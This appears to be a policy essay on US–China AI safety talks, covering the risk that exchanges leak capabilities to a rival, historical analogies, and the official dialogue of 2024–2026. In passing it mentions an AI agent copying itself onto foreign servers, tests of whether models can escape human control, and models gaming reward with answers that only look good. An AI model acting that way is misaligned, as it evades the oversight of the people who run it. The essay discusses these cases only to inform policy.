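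Nobody can enforce what the participants sign. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Noema article that prints their Venice statement, describes the remedy they proposed there, an international body through which countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Only governments could set up such a body, and in September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Xue Lan, who signed the Venice statement, said in April 2026 that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

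R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, replies that enforcement is not its job. Governments can use an idea from the talks or deny any connection with it, which lets participants explore proposals that officials could not risk raising. This defence works best when officials are looking for ideas. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI, the two governments had a reason to revisit what the unofficial groups had prepared. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the agreement significant and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. China-US Focus recommends the same practical emphasis for unofficial talks, especially exercises in which experts from both countries act out an AI incident, because these show in advance how each side would react to a real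 one.

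## What an AI safety exchange can leak to a rival

Experts who meet to make AI safer could also help a rival build more powerful AI. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in the dialogues between China and the West. The evidence about older scientific exchanges is better but mixed.

### What the Soviet Union gained from open science

The 1982 panel under Dale Corson, which found that open science contributed little to Soviet military technology, relied partly on secret evidence. Six of its members held top security clearances and met twice with the intelligence agencies. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) summarises what they learned. A senior intelligence official had suggested that Soviet and East European spy services were involved in about 70% of acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. The official attributed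 most of the rest to legal purchases and open publications, and a very small percentage to exchanges of scientists and students. The subpanel agreed with this estimate.

Some Soviet visitors abused the exchanges, for example by trying to evade travel limits or passing material to intelligence officers. But the subpanel found it hard to link any of these episodes to a significant gain for a particular Soviet weapon.

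The subpanel admitted that the evidence has gaps. The agencies had concentrated on the larger losses and had not looked closely at open communication, and it is hard in any case to trace an idea from a seminar into a weapon. Losses may also have been low partly because the government screened visitors from communist countries. An interagency committee formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened and thought about a third of those posed significant problems. It usually asked for changes and let the visit go ahead. The subpanel warned that private exchanges would be harder to monitor, and most of today's AI dialogues are private.

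The full panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), was more concerned about the know-how that a visitor picks up during a long stay on a research project. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four tests at once:

- It is developing rapidly and moves quickly from basic science to application.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
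- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Advanced AI moves quickly into use and has military applications. But much of what experts discuss at safety meetings would fail the last test, because Chinese laboratories do similar research. A training method known only to American companies could pass all four tests.

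### Civil nuclear aid and weapons programmes

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying research reactors.

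A government that already wants a bomb may seek civil help first, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. Several scholars replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Miller's later findings in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) were more reassuring. Countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, and among countries that did seek them, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also draws foreign inspectors and intelligence services and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

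Both results could be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide help and Miller counted programmes to generate electricity. A country can send its scientists abroad for training without ever building a power station.

For AI, Fuhrmann's finding is mainly a warning about long-term training and joint work. It is less relevant to a two-day meeting, or to a country like China that already has a large AI industry. By Miller's argument, contact can also make a rival's programme easier to watch, as it did when American visitors collected rock samples at China's nuclear test site.

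### What the China Initiative did to research

Another way to estimate what a rival gains from contact is to see what happens when contact shrinks. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran until 2022. A few months earlier, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, started investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, about 90% of them over links with China.

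The China Initiative found few spies at universities. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) note in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* that only a small share of the cases included charges of economic espionage, and that many concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or income. Thorp (2022), the editor of *Science*, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp opposed the campaign, however, and weak court cases do not prove that nothing leaked.

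The campaign did reduce scientific contact. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared changes in output after 2018 between about 35,000 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China and about 78,000 who had worked only with other foreigners. The scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer papers than expected, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it.

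Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. Citations to the first group fell by 13% relative to the second, and the number of papers it published in leading journals fell by about 12%. The best researchers, and those in fields that Americans dominated, lost the most. Aghion and colleagues think China probably lost more overall than the United States, because more of its research depended on the partnership.

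These figures give some support to restrictions, since working with Americans evidently made Chinese scientists more productive. But they measure influence on other scientists, mostly in open research with no military use. Jia and colleagues also found that the fields hit hardest by the investigations grew more slowly in the United States as well as China.

Some American scientists lost funding without being accused of anything. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, found that after 2018, American scientists and engineers who had often published with Chinese colleagues received 17.5% less federal funding a year than similar scientists with other foreign partners. Many moved to new topics, which helped limit the loss except in sensitive fields such as electronics.

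### American limits on research with China in 2026

The US government has tightened its rules again this year. In July the National Science Foundation said it would replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with restricted institutions and their employees, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. The Pentagon then added some of China's most prominent universities to its research blacklist, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily. Later in August, *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), in the same newspaper, reported critics' warnings that a proposed rule for all federally funded research would lead to a "near-complete decoupling".

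The Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). On 19 October the Pentagon announced that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations. The Select Committee on the CCP, the House committee on competition with China, said in a press release that the audits protected American technological dominance (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

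These exclusions work mainly through federal money, so they affect joint research more than privately funded talks. A university that fears for its grants may still discourage its staff from attending such talks. The bans also depend on the institution, so a project on detecting AI-generated images could fall under the same ban as one on guiding missiles, although the image project would leak far less.

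### How a safety method can make AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of overlap between safety and capability. Developers start with a model trained to continue text. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers get high scores from the second.

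A model trained on human preferences learns to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent if people prefer refusals, and becomes more useful if they prefer clear and correct answers. The same method can also serve values that the other side rejects. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that it can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as well as to respect freedom and equality.

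Researchers published the basic method of training AI models on human judgments in 2017, and Chinese developers use it, so an exchange could not leak it now. An exchange could still leak details that companies keep private, such as how to choose the people who judge a model's answers, or how to stop a model from winning high scores with answers that only look good.

RAND gives two less obvious examples. A test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks can also serve as training in how to carry them out. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases suggested more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

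Other safety research overlaps less with capability. Guest and Williams suggest sharing methods for detecting abnormal model behavior, keeping models from seeking power, and preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. A model that avoids gaining power may even be less capable at some tasks. But a method that does not make a model more capable can still make its owner more willing to use it. RAND compares this to a driver who drives faster with better seatbelts and brakes, and to the American worry about giving Pakistan nuclear locks.

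### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues divide the dangers of joint safety research into four risks:

- **Advancing the frontier.** The work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, including in ways that neither side wants.
- **Helping the rival more.** The weaker side could learn more than the stronger side and close the gap.
- **Exposing secrets.** Partners could reveal sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate the damage an AI cyberattack could do, for example, they might have to describe weak points in a power grid.
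- **Opening a way to do harm.** A partner could plant a hidden flaw in shared software, or misuse computers provided for the project.

They then rate these risks in four areas of research. Verification means technical ways of checking a claim, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared tools and computers. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

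| | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Opening a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

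Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols as areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification usually confirms a claim the developer has already made, so an inspector can check how much computing power was used in training without learning how to train a better model. Similarly, the seismometers in Kazakhstan could detect nuclear tests without revealing how to build a better weapon.

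Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre could see its security systems or find weaknesses in its hardware. A partner might also build a hidden flaw into the checking system to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder to keep one hidden.

Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their methods can also be used to improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Tests for help with biological weapons would also expose specialist knowledge about the weapons, unlike tests for false or biased answers.

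The ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure leaks, attach probabilities to their labels or estimate the benefits of cooperation. Several of them have a stake in dialogue, including two from the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. They say the ratings are no reason to avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether.

The form of contact may matter as much as the subject. A year in a rival's laboratory working on verification could pass on more know-how than an afternoon's talk about evaluations, and the ratings do not separate the two. The Corson panel had this worry about long visits. RAND is also more cautious about the subject. It suggests avoiding technical cooperation and instead discussing topics such as risk management and incident reporting, where it thinks the United States has something to learn. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND published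 this advice required some form of incident reporting.

### What a rival can infer

Guest and Williams also warn that participants can reveal how capable their country's systems are. This can happen without anyone explaining anything technical. Suppose an American participant mentions that her company has started testing its models for help with biological weapons. Her Chinese colleagues may conclude that the models have become good enough at biology to need the test. If the American side keeps bringing up AI cyberattacks, listeners may decide that it has seen something alarming in an unreleased model. They could be wrong, but they might still report it to their government.

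Guest and Williams would keep discussion to published research and to rules that need no private information. They separate tests of whether a model could attack someone from tests of whether it could escape human control, for example by copying itself to another computer. They would more readily share methods for testing escape, because a government can hardly use a model's ability to escape its control as a weapon against a rival. But they acknowledge that testing a model's ability to act alone may also help someone build a better AI agent.

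It is less clear whether revealing abilities makes an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models. One, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, suggests that a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's progress. In the other, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Both models assume that each developer acts like a single rational person, but a company with thousands of staff and a government monitoring it may not. A government that overestimates its rival's progress might also be less alarmed when it learns the truth.

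### An illustration with invented numbers

A hypothetical example shows how the benefit of sharing a safety method could compare with the risk of a leak. Suppose a rival's AI has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would do us 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 2. If sharing the method cuts that chance to 1.5%, our expected loss falls by 0.5. Suppose the exchange also has a 10% chance of leaking something that would do us 4 units of harm, an expected loss of 0.4. Sharing then leaves us better off by 0.1.

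Suppose the rival trades half its safety gain for speed, perhaps by releasing models sooner. The chance of an accident then falls only to 1.75%, and our gain drops to 0.25. Sharing now leaves us 0.15 worse off, even before we count the harm from a faster rival.

In general, sharing pays if

*p* × *r* × *H* × (1 − *s*) > *q* × *L*

where *p* is the original chance of an accident, *r* is the fraction by which sharing cuts it, *H* is the harm from an accident, *s* is the share of the safety gain that the rival spends on speed, *q* is the chance of a leak, and *L* is its cost. With the numbers above, sharing stops paying once the rival spends more than a fifth of its safety gain. If the subject were a protocol, with a 1% chance of a leak, sharing would pay until the rival had spent 92% of it.

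The inputs to this calculation are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the assumed harm from an accident. If that harm is set at 200, sharing is worthwhile even when the rival gives up half of the safety gain for speed. The two models that Guest and Williams describe cover what competitors know about each other's progress but do not estimate how much safety a rival would trade for speed, so they do not settle the question.

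People who favour sharing often add that Chinese researchers would discover most methods before long. That makes a leak less harmful, but it also makes sharing a safety method less useful, since the rival would soon have had it anyway. The argument is stronger when the talks persuade a rival to use a safety method it already knows about, because then there is little left to leak.

### Other ways a rival can learn

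A rival can learn more about AI from most other sources than from a safety dialogue, and published research is the easiest to use. The subpanel of Deutch and colleagues reported that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union worked on sifting and distributing unclassified foreign technical material, but doubted that this was an efficient way to speed up weapons work. A researcher in Shanghai can now find a new American paper within minutes. At a meeting, she might also learn which papers the Americans take seriously and which promising methods failed, since researchers often do not publish their failures. That could save her laboratory some time.

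Developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rival's engineers can test such a model, study its internals and train it further, which would teach them more than a conversation about it.

A leak matters less if the rival is only a few months behind, because the rival may soon make the same discovery. RAND replies that even a few months could be an important advantage if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. This is a good reason to keep unpublished training methods out of safety meetings, but a weaker reason to avoid discussing incident reports or ways to count chips.

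A rival can learn much more by hiring an engineer than by meeting with her, because she brings years of tacit knowledge, including habits she might not think to mention in a talk. Restrictions on contact can add to this loss by driving scientists away. Jia and colleagues found signs that American scientists with Chinese partners became more likely to leave the United States after 2018. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, found that fear of investigation led some to consider leaving, especially junior faculty and people with federal grants. Those who considered leaving may not have left, and not all who left would have gone to China. But one experienced AI engineer who moved to a Chinese company could take more knowledge with her than many safety dialogues would pass on.

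A rival can steal what no participant would agree to share. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets a working copy without having to understand how the developers made it. Espionage was the main channel in the Soviet case, and probably how China obtained the warhead secrets described in the Cox report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on general standards for protecting weights, as long as each keeps its own security measures secret.

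A dialogue could make theft easier, because it gives a foreign intelligence service a list of well-informed people, with their travel dates and hotels. Guest and Williams leave this danger out of their analysis and ask others to study it. In the meantime, organisers can ask participants to leave their work laptops at home.

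## Official US–China AI talks and the charge of lending legitimacy

Talks between rivals can do political harm even if no secrets leak, because the meeting itself may give the other government standing or bargaining power. This objection applies most directly to official talks. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, and not again until September 2026.

### Geneva and the two-year gap

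The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other side, with support from officials of the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

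Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American side differently, saying that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel without the agencies that can test advanced models. Both accounts could be right if experts attended but their agencies had no lasting role.

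In separate statements, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to the chip controls. Apart from the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons that November, little came of the meeting, and the channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office.

### The agreements of May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement, but Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. But Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according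 to Concordia AI, but they began after about 18.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they also held the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents, and the talks left out chip export controls.

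Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to an incident channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would come "by November". The Chinese text kept the term "AI" and said "in November", the month Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported. Yet according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name.

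### What happened in November

The fullest description of the November agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, in a post that the financial news site Wallstreetcn reprinted as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian that September's talks were too short to settle specifics. In November the two sides might therefore define a "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian also called for more countries to have a say in AI governance.

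On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that there had been technical-level talks but "we don't have anything to announce" (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

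Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the promised round of the AI dialogue took place there or anywhere else. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報). Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still described the round as planned for November in an opinion article for Caixin.

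The only new result reported is a pledge on military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The word "major" could exclude many operations, and a human can be "involved" by pressing a button that a machine recommends. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

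### What the unofficial talks contributed

Participants in the unofficial dialogues called for cooperation before the leaders agreed to it. Fu Ying did so at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University published a list of narrow topics for the two governments, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Four months later, Bessent proposed a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

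The order of events suggests a connection, but Bessent could have found the idea elsewhere. RAND had already recommended discussing incident reporting with China, and Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. No public record shows that Bessent or his staff took the proposal from a dialogue.

New AI models probably did more than any dialogue to bring the governments together, and both governments could learn about those models without private meetings. Singer writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of attacks on American banks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, also pointed to Mythos as a reason to manage AI risks.

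The unofficial talks may have helped indirectly by giving officials more to discuss. Singer thinks the conversation was impossible in 2024 because only one side took the most extreme risks seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks gave results similar to his company's.

### Who would act on a warning

Asia Society argues that a leaders' agreement can fail even when both leaders mean it, because neither government has an agency with both the expertise to judge an advanced model and the authority to act. In such cases, it says, their endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

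If an American company discovered that one of its AI agents had copied itself onto servers in China, it would first have to tell the US government. The agency best able to judge the danger is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, but companies work with it voluntarily and it has no power over what they release. The National Security Agency knows more about cyberattacks, but it also carries them out and would hesitate to tell a rival what it had seen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and the Treasury does not usually handle AI.

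A warning would run into similar problems in Beijing. The internet regulator, several ministries, the police, the security services and the army all have a stake in AI, and no single body clearly has the job of evaluating the most advanced models. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

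American politics has widened the gap. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. An executive order on AI that month set up classified testing for dangerous cyber abilities but let companies decline.

The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, since neither country wants terrorists to get help with such weapons from a model. The US nuclear weapons agency has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. But such tests can reveal knowledge about the weapons, so experts can say little about the subject on which their governments agree most. Singer would let the two sides compare how they organise adversarial testing,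 but not reveal their prompts or the specialist biology they feed into models.

The new dialogue has more political weight than the Geneva talks because Bessent and He answer almost directly to their presidents. It is not known how many people who test models for a living have joined them.

### "Chips for safety"

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would relax its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington rejected the idea in 2024 and should reject it again. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable, and he would limit the talks to extreme risks that both countries want to avoid.

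There are good reasons to keep safety talks apart from trade. If Washington exchanged chips for safety promises, China could keep the chips after the promises lapsed, and Washington has no reliable way to check most such promises. If Beijing learned it could get concessions for safety measures, it would have a reason to withhold measures it might otherwise take for its own protection. Linking the subjects would also let a tariff dispute shut down a channel meant for emergencies.

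The argument for linking safety measures to chip exports is that some of the measures are burdensome, and a government that thinks it is behind may not accept them without getting something in return. A deal might make sense if inspectors could verify the measures and the United States released chips in stages. Without verification, the United States would be trading chips for a statement it could not check.

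The dialogue's structure does not separate AI from trade. China's commerce ministry said, according to state broadcaster CCTV, that He and Bessent had discussed AI in their role as lead trade negotiators and that follow-up work would go through the trade mechanism. The two men kept chips out of the New York talks, but they could put chips back on the agenda.

So far China has gained no visible relief. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also describes the chip dispute as unresolved. The governments are negotiating tariff cuts on about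 $30 billion of goods from each side, mostly farm products and consumer goods. Nothing suggests these cuts are in return for AI talks, but an informal deal linking the two would be hard for outsiders to detect.

### Chinese suspicions

Some Chinese experts suspect the United States of using safety to protect its lead in AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on incident reporting, testing and nuclear command, but she wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

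American officials have given her some grounds for this. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His first aim for the talks, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, including many Chinese companies. The aim may still be right, since terrorists can download these models as easily as anyone else. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether American companies would give up anything comparable.

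Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service. Chinese officials have long wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules, and the United States has refused to endorse this.

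### Whether the talks gave Beijing legitimacy

American critics of Pugwash said that it let Moscow look peaceful, and the same charge is easy to make about AI talks. By meeting the Americans as an equal, China can look responsible and strengthen its claim to shape world rules. But the people making this charge are easier to identify in the Soviet disputes than in this one. The former American officials whom Singer mentions are sceptical of official AI dialogue, and the failure he cites is that the Geneva talks achieved little, not that they made Beijing look good.

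Chinese state media have used the official talks for prestige. On 1 October a commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net said the dialogue would provide a "great-power example" for governing AI worldwide. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports similar praise from Beijing. The prestige in these pieces comes from the two presidents, not from any scientist.

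Experts played a supporting role in the coverage. Yuyuan Tantian said it had spoken to leading participants in the unofficial dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, and had found that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) favourably covered a discussion at the Brookings Institution. This publicity was mild compared with Moscow's 1957 campaign among its scientists for a test ban.

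The American government has sought credit too. Bessent listed the planned AI talks among the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit, and the military pledge among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. If talks confer legitimacy, both leaders seem to have gained it.

Beijing's gain has not turned into influence over American policy, and Washington's supply-chain agreement went in the opposite direction. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Unofficial experts add little to the standing of a government whose leader met the American president three times in 2026. The charge of lending legitimacy would carry more weight against scientists who dealt with an isolated government, such as South Africa's once was.

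### The standing of safety researchers

Contact can also raise the standing of people who want their own government to be more careful, and this may matter more than its effect on the state's standing. A Chinese researcher who warns about loss of control competes for attention with officials concerned about growth, censorship and catching up with the United States. She has better evidence that the danger is real when Anthropic's co-founder says that her laboratory's tests agree with his company's. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations made its case by citing the *International AI Safety Report*, written by scientists from many countries.

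The governments could also lend legitimacy to researchers by giving them a place in the talks. The obvious Chinese candidates work at Shanghai AI Laboratory and in the China AI Safety and Development Association. A regular Chinese counterpart would give officials in Washington a reason to protect CAISI, which the Asia Society thinks any serious effort to engage China on advanced models has to include. If only trade negotiators attend, researchers on both sides will gain much less.

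Foreign approval can also count against a researcher, as Chinese weapons scientists found when people at home believed that their bombs depended on American secrets. Judging by Cai's objection, the same could happen in AI. If the United States writes the definitions and China only signs them, a Chinese scientist who asks for stricter tests may look as if she is arguing for the United States. Her position would be stronger if some of the tests were written in Shanghai and American companies had to pass them too.
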